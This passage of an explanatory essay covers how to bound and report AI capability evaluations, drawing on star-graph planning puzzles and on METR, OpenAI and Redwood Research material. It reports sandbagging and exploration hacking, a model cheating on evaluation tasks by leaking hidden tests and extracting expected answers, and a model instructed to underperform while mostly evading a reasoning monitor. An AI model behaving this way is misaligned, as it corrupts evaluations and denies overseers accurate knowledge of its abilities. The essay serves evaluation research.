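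When the concern is what other people could do with the model, the testers mostly need to be more capable than those people. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The contractors are more numerous and probably more skilled, so the terrorists will probably fail at anything the contractors fail to achieve. But the contractors could not stand in for the entire open-source community, and developers have to repeat the test as training methods improve.

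Suppose OpenAI spent a month trying to train GPT-5.4 to plan ten steps on star graphs, using millions of puzzles, and never succeeded. That would be good evidence that a customer with 100 examples would fail too, but much weaker evidence about a rival company that had stolen the weights and could spend a year on the problem. The upper bound would apply only to a particular group of people, with limited resources, for a limited time.

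The model itself may also hold back during tests and do better later. Redwood Research argues that fine-tuning can deal with this if whatever makes the model underperform on the test also affects it during training, the training penalizes the underperformance with a higher loss or a lower reward, and the training removes what it penalizes. The model's test score after training should then be close to the best it can do.

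The first two conditions are easy to meet on star graphs, because the same program generates the training and test puzzles along with their correct answers. The argument fails at the third condition. GPT-4o's failed training on six-step puzzles showed that training can penalize a failure many times without finding weights that would correct it, even when such weights exist.

Redwood Research expects better results when a model is holding back, because "do your best" is a simple rule that training should be able to instil with few examples. A method for tracing a path is much harder to find, so the argument is stronger as a limit on what a model can already do than on what it could learn.

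Redwood Research raises many objections to its own argument, and some apply even if the model isn't devious. Expert demonstrations are expensive, so a developer may have too few of them to bring out an ability. The people who grade or demonstrate a task may be worse at it than the model, and human strategies may not suit the model. For example, in one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did.

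Training and test tasks may also differ in ways that matter. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, the model could hold back on just one of the other five, and training would never correct this. Even on the training tasks, rare underperformance has little effect on the average loss, so training may not remove it.

Reinforcement learning is also vulnerable to exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a promising strategy and so never receives a reward for it. Redwood Research thinks developers could often prevent this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does. This wouldn't help with strategies that no human has thought of.

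Some abilities might be impossible to train directly. For example, a future model might learn from experience by updating an internal state over weeks of work. Training it on such long periods could be impractical because the usual algorithms work poorly over very long sequences, but the ability might still emerge from training on shorter ones. If the model then deliberately underperformed, the developer would have no way to train it to do better.

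Developers can test elicitation methods on models deliberately made to underperform, such as Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models. Researchers know what these models can do with the password, so they can check whether a method recovers those abilities without it. But such tests can't show whether the method would also bring out greater abilities that nobody has observed.

### What each level of access would allow

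Outside evaluators could check a developer's claims if they had more access than the public interface gives. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below. The levels also cover information about the model and time to test it. The last column of the table applies the levels to star graphs.

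| Level | Main access to the model | What an evaluator could learn about star graphs |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompting before release, the full written reasoning, and saved versions from earlier in training | A better lower bound, and when in training the skill appeared |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and the probabilities of output tokens | A measured discovery ceiling for a stated training method |
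| AL3 | Internal activations, a training objective of the evaluator's choice, and details of the training data | How the model plans, what it practised, and what other kinds of training achieve |

At AL1, the evaluator could confirm that GPT-5.4 wrote no hidden reasoning and compare its scores before and after reasoning training. But the evaluator would still have a prompted score, and would be just as uncertain about what further training would add.

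The evaluator would need AL2 to run the experiment that Xu and colleagues ran on GPT-4o, and could then repeat it. If 20 separate training runs on eight-step puzzles all failed, that would rule out a success rate above about 14% for that method, at 95% confidence. This is an upper limit, but only on the success rate of one method with one amount of data. Token probabilities would help detect weak skills. A model may give the right node a slightly higher probability than the others and still answer wrongly, and without the probabilities the evaluator would need hundreds of puzzles to notice the difference.

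AL3 would let the evaluator look for the intermediate nodes in the model's activations and try training objectives that the developer's usual service doesn't offer. The activations would also show how many layers the model has, which the evaluator needs for a depth bound. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tested this level of access on a closed model.

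Most evaluators had much less access and time. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators often had only black-box access, meaning they could send prompts and read the replies but not see inside the model. They often had days rather than weeks, and two organizations that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. All three levels call for at least 20 working days. A short test limits the conclusions even when access is good, because evaluators have no time to repair a failed training run or try a second method.

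Developers have serious reasons for limiting access. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model may find ways around its safeguards, which would help attackers if they leaked. Token probabilities can reveal the network's width, which a company may regard as a trade secret, and access to activations and gradients makes it easier to copy parts of the model. An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release.

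Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. The model can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators work through a controlled interface, with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and a record of what they did. They think frontier companies could provide AL2 today. Their case is weaker for AL3, because some tools for giving full access without exposing secrets are still too slow or cumbersome for very large models.

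Measuring a discovery ceiling on star graphs would require even less access than AL2. An evaluator could send OpenAI files of training puzzles and test questions, and OpenAI could train the copies itself and return only the answers. The puzzles are harmless, and the evaluator would never handle the weights or see a safety filter. The evaluator would have to trust OpenAI to do the training, but could partly check this by hiding a pattern in one of the files. For instance, every training puzzle containing node 99 could have a wrong answer, the source's highest-numbered neighbour. If the returned answers followed the same rule, the evaluator would know somebody had trained the model on the file.

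## How to state the result and its uncertainty

An outside evaluator of GPT-5.4 can give a well-supported lower bound and a rough estimate, but no useful upper bound. The lower bound and the estimate are both close to seven steps, so the evaluator has to make clear which one they are reporting.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Without examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 solved 25 of 100 six-step puzzles with ten branches. The usual 95% confidence interval for that score runs from about 18% to 34%. With three examples in the prompt, the model solved 42 of 100, well outside the interval. The interval is still correct, because it describes only how far the score might move if the evaluator drew 100 new puzzles and kept everything else the same, including the prompt.

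A confidence interval covers only sampling error, which comes from the particular puzzles the evaluator happened to draw and shrinks as more are used. With 10,000 puzzles, the interval around 25% would extend less than one percentage point on either side, so it would be even further from the 42% that the model reached with examples.

Elicitation shortfall is the difference between the performance the evaluator got from the model and the performance the best procedure would have got. It makes a model look less able than it is. Nobody can calculate a confidence interval for it, because that would require a random sample of all the prompts and training methods that someone might try. An evaluator can only describe what they tried and how much each attempt improved performance.

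Not knowing how a model was trained doesn't change its score, but it affects what evaluators can conclude from the score, such as whether the model can discover a method without being taught.

Widening the interval to account for the prompt and the training data, for example by reporting "five to twelve steps", would put an invented number on two kinds of uncertainty that nobody has measured. Readers would also no longer know what could reduce the uncertainty. More puzzles won't make up for a bad prompt, and neither more puzzles nor better prompts will show what was in the training data.

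### A checklist, filled in for GPT-5.4

| What to report | GPT-5.4 on star graphs |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 through OpenAI's interface, with reasoning effort "none" and instructions to return only the answer |
| Elicitation and its budget | One prompt without examples and one with three; no training |
| Score and interval | One for each depth and number of branches; for example, 42% at six steps with ten branches (95% interval 33% to 52%) |
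| Smallest effect the test could detect | With 100 puzzles, a pass takes a skill of 0.18 with ten branches and 0.44 with two |
| Direction of the bound | Lower |
| Premises | The setting stops all written reasoning; the puzzle has no shortcut; fine-tuning does at least as well as three examples (the ordering premise) |
| Unknown about training | Whether OpenAI trained the model on path-finding, at what depths, and with or without written solutions |
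| What would change the conclusion | A prompt that works at eight steps would raise the bound; signs of hidden reasoning, or repeated failures of fine-tuning at seven steps, would undermine it |

The exact version matters because developers sometimes test one version and release another. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by thezvi, quotes a post defending OpenAI's low scores for o1 on tests of dangerous abilities. The post explains that the scores came from an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) that was worse at following instructions. Those scores may still have been valid lower bounds for the released model, but a reader who thought they measured that model would have underestimated its abilities.

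A report also needs a date and a record of corrections. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. On 22 September, it revised the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the test wrongly. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, according to the update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

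METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. To estimate it, METR times human experts on a set of software tasks and has a model attempt the same tasks. The horizon is the task length, measured in expert time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

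METR's account of its elicitation in that report is a good example to follow for the budget entry. METR allowed the model 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far, and found that tokens beyond 5 million made only a modest difference. It also tried two other scaffolds, meaning software that gives the model tools and manages its work. Both seemed to do worse, and with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold the horizon was below an hour. Readers can tell from this that a larger token budget would probably not have changed the result much, but that a completely different approach might have.

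Xu and colleagues could have given similar information about GPT-5.4 by testing it with one, three, ten and 30 examples in the prompt. If the score had levelled off by ten, the bound would be a better guide to what prompting can achieve. If it had still been rising at 30, readers would know that seven was probably too low.

### Premises that only the developer can confirm

METR also lists what it had to take on trust. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it put its key assumptions in a table beside OpenAI's statements about them. One assumption was that OpenAI had not trained the model in a way that would make METR's results misleading, and OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. Another was that METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence, and OpenAI stated that it had shared any tools or elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically. METR notes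 that it did not verify these statements independently.

This arrangement would let a reader see which conclusion to doubt if OpenAI later turned out to have withheld a useful technique. METR reported in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to a similar "assurance checklist" made it more confident in its results for GPT-5.

One such question is whether OpenAI knows of any prompt or training run that has taken GPT-5.4 past seven steps on this kind of puzzle. OpenAI could answer without revealing anything about the training data. A "yes" would show that seven steps is not the ceiling, but a "no" would be less conclusive, because OpenAI may never have tried to exceed seven.

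Evaluators who receive private information usually give up some freedom over what they publish. METR tested OpenAI's models under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve METR's report. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) says that it changed no conclusions because of this review. But it warns that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Researchers who test a model as ordinary customers learn less about it but can publish more freely. A report should state which arrangement applied.

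### The result in three sentences

For GPT-5.4, a statement that keeps these matters apart could read:

> With reasoning switched off and three solved examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 (version 2026-03-05) beat guessing on star-graph puzzles up to seven steps deep. It did not beat guessing at eight steps, but the test would probably have missed a skill below about 0.16. If fine-tuning on final answers does at least as well as this prompt, the model's discovery ceiling is at least seven steps. If fine-tuning adds about as much as it did in four weaker models, the ceiling is between seven and nine. This result does not show that GPT-5.4 cannot learn to plan more deeply, that it found its method without being taught, or that the same limit applies to other tasks or newer models.

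The first sentence reports what happened and would remain true if both premises failed. The second gives the bound and the estimate, each with the premise it needs. The range of seven to nine has no percentage because one can't be calculated from four models of a different kind. The third sentence lists the conclusions that readers are most likely to draw on their own.

Shorter versions tend to misstate the result. "The ceiling is seven" presents a lower bound as an exact value and leaves out the task and the training method. "GPT-5.4 cannot plan eight steps" treats failure with one prompt as proof that the model lacks the ability. "GPT-5.4 reaches only seven steps" is accurate apart from the word "only", which suggests an upper bound that nobody has established.

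Writing "we are 95% confident that the ceiling is at least seven" is a mistake because the 95% could come only from the puzzle statistics, while the claim also depends on the ordering premise. Nobody has estimated the probability that this premise holds for GPT-5.4. Writing "GPT-5.4 discovered a seven-step strategy" is also a mistake, because it is a claim about training that only OpenAI could confirm.

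Even a result stated in a few words can name the procedure and avoid claiming a ceiling. The abstract by Xu and colleagues does this well: GPT-5.4 "attains seven under few-shot prompting".

### When the scoring rule changes the answer

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a confidence interval can capture little of the uncertainty in a result. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it put hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

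| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none stated |

The estimates of 71 and 270 hours both lie outside the interval of 5 to 40 hours because that interval was calculated under the usual rule. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval in the second row extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

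When METR ran the same check on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, counting the cheating as success raised the model's horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. In June 2026, the same choice changed the result by a factor of more than 20. Evaluators should therefore repeat such checks for every model, even if they made little difference for earlier ones.

METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave 11.3 hours. This may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Publishing all three figures, rather than 11.3 hours alone, lets readers see how much the result depends on how cheating is counted. Star graphs avoid this difficulty because the model has no tools and the answer is a single number.

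METR's result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a lower bound, "at least 16 hours". METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder quotes METR as calling them "unstable and less meaningful" than measurements in ranges with more tasks, and reports that METR gives no precise estimates above 16 hours. Even below 16 hours, the error has historically been about a factor of two in each direction, according to a January note by METR (2026). The error grew as models began to solve most of the tasks.

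"At least 16 hours" and "at least seven steps" are lower bounds for different reasons. METR ran out of tasks that were long enough, so raising its bound would require longer ones. Xu and colleagues had no way to train the model. Deeper star graphs are easy to make, but they wouldn't have helped, because GPT-5.4 had already failed at eight steps. A reader can't tell from "at least" alone what would raise the number, which is why the checklist includes its last entry.

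### Lower and upper bounds in one system card

A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, risks and safeguards at release. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI clearly states the elicitation shortfall. It writes that its evaluations "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities" and that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more than its tests did.

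OpenAI also calculates a "conservative upper bound" for its biology tests. The model refuses some questions because of its safety training, so OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer. For most of the tests, the threshold is the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile. For the tacit-knowledge test, it comes from the experts' most common answers.

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
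|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changes the result of the tacit-knowledge test, which has 60 questions and a threshold of 48. Astra answered 38 correctly and, for safety reasons, did not fully answer another 16. If it had answered those 16, it would have scored between 38 and 54. OpenAI assumes the worst case and treats Astra as above the threshold.

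The same scores can be both a lower bound and an upper bound because the two bounds concern different quantities. Counting refusals as correct gives an upper bound on what Astra would have scored with the same prompts if it had never refused, but it doesn't limit what Astra could score with a better prompt or after fine-tuning. Without this explanation, a reader who sees "upper bound" could easily think that OpenAI had ruled out more than it had.

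Astra passed none of four tests for more advanced biological abilities, and OpenAI concludes from these low scores that the model doesn't need the safeguards reserved for its highest risk level. OpenAI had good reasons to take the scores seriously, because it also tested a version of the model trained not to refuse and used unpublished laboratory data in several of the tests. But the card lists prompting and scaffolding as the elicitation methods OpenAI tried, and includes fine-tuning among the methods that might bring out more ability. The conclusion therefore depends on a premise much like the tracking premise, that the scores are close to what further elicitation would achieve.

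The same card shows that a low score can mislead. In a test that OpenAI has since retired, Astra had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Each question had one right answer, so picking a protein at random should have been right about a fifth of the time, but Astra scored 0%. OpenAI had not told it how many of the five would bind, so the result may partly reflect how it interpreted the question. A score that far below chance is a reason to look at the answers before concluding anything about the model's knowledge of proteins.

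A model could also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. An evaluator therefore can't rule out deliberate underperformance just because the written reasoning looks honest, though these results don't show that Astra underperforms without being told to.

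### Which way the bound points outside the test

A bound can change direction when the claim moves from the test to practical use. OpenAI treats its scores as lower bounds on what a model might do. METR treats its time horizons as rough upper bounds on what a model does in practice, because models rarely do as well on messy real work as on tidy benchmark tasks. It cites models that could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. Time horizons also vary greatly by type of task. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software work.

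GPT-5.4 might silently plan fewer steps in a realistic setting than the seven it managed on star graphs, because it would first have to work out which facts matter. It might also plan more, since Xu and colleagues point out that real tasks often contain hints and partial feedback that star graphs deliberately leave out, and these might help a model get around the limit. A report should therefore describe seven as a lower bound for star graphs, without claiming that it is a lower or upper bound for other tasks.

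The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, makes a carefully limited claim in OpenAI's card for Astra. The institute measured each model's time horizon, which reflects the difficulty of the competition maths problems the model can solve half the time without written reasoning. Astra's was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure, and that the institute had limited time. It concludes that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but says it did not test whether Astra succeeds in doing so and makes no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall.

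That jump also shows why a statement about GPT-5.4 needs a date. Competition problems are very different from star graphs, so the result doesn't measure how many steps Astra can plan. But Xu and colleagues were writing before Astra existed when they said the limit was unlikely to vanish abruptly in "the most capable current models", so applying that claim to later models goes beyond their evidence.

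### What "appropriate" access leaves open

Official documents are of limited help to evaluators in describing their access. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, along with information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, this can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, none of which the Code describes. They suggest that the three phrases correspond to their own three access levels, the lowest of which lets evaluators query a model but not train it. If they are right, a company could provide "appropriate" access that still left evaluators unable to measure a discovery ceiling.

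AEF-1, a standard that Charnock and colleagues also describe, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access "to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This is more useful because it ties the access to the claim. Under that rule, the public interface is enough for reporting GPT-5.4's few-shot score but not its discovery ceiling.

Until the rules are more precise, a report should describe the access itself rather than call it "appropriate". For GPT-5.4, one sentence can explain that evaluators prompted the model through the public interface, with no training, no token probabilities and no information from OpenAI beyond what it had published.

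### Whether to say that a model can't

Evaluators disagree about how far beyond the observed result a report should go. The most cautious option is to publish only the lower bound. A bound based on a genuine success stays true even if people later find better prompts, and it can't falsely reassure anyone who reads it correctly. METR's "at least 16 hours" is clearly a bound of this kind rather than an exact measurement.

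People who have to make a decision need an estimate of the true value. If the report doesn't give one, many will use the bound itself, which is fairly certain to be too low or, at best, exactly right. An evaluator who has compared prompting with training in four other models can make that estimate better than someone reading the summary.

METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how to add an estimate with a stated range. To estimate how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months, METR resampled its data many times, projected the trend forward from each sample, and took the value that 97.5% of the projections stayed below. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR raised this to 20 hours to cover other reasonable ways of projecting the trend, and warned that a technical breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could make the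 estimate wrong.

Later results show both the value and the weakness of such a range. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol measured 11.3 hours under METR's usual rule, well below the projection for April, but far above even 20 hours under either of the other two rules. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its tracker in May, was already above 16 hours. METR had based its projection on OpenAI's models and has since enlarged its set of tasks, so the Anthropic model doesn't refute it. But METR had years of data on many models, while the range of seven to nine steps for GPT-5.4 relies on only four, all weaker than GPT-5.4. A report should present that range as a judgement and name those models.

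Others would go further and reject any claim that a model lacks an ability unless the evaluator has trained the model. Their case is strong because training brought out far more ability than ordinary prompts did, both in GPT-4o on five-step puzzles and in Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models.

Taken strictly, though, this rule would forbid claiming that a model can't do a task even when evaluators can train it, because GPT-4o failed at six-step puzzles when trained on them but did better than guessing after training on five-step ones.

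People also have to act on incomplete evidence. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, although it trusted none of its three time-horizon estimates and did not list fine-tuning among the access it received. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That is a reasonable basis when the ability is well beyond anything similar models have shown. GPT-5.4 has no such margin at eight steps, because it succeeded at seven.

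A claim that a model cannot do a task is easier to defend when it specifies who is using the model, how they are using it, and how well the model would have to perform. The evidence supports saying that GPT-5.4 does not reliably solve eight-step puzzles when a customer gives it three examples and switches off its reasoning. A model with a skill of 0.9 under these conditions would almost certainly have passed the test, even with only 100 puzzles of each kind.
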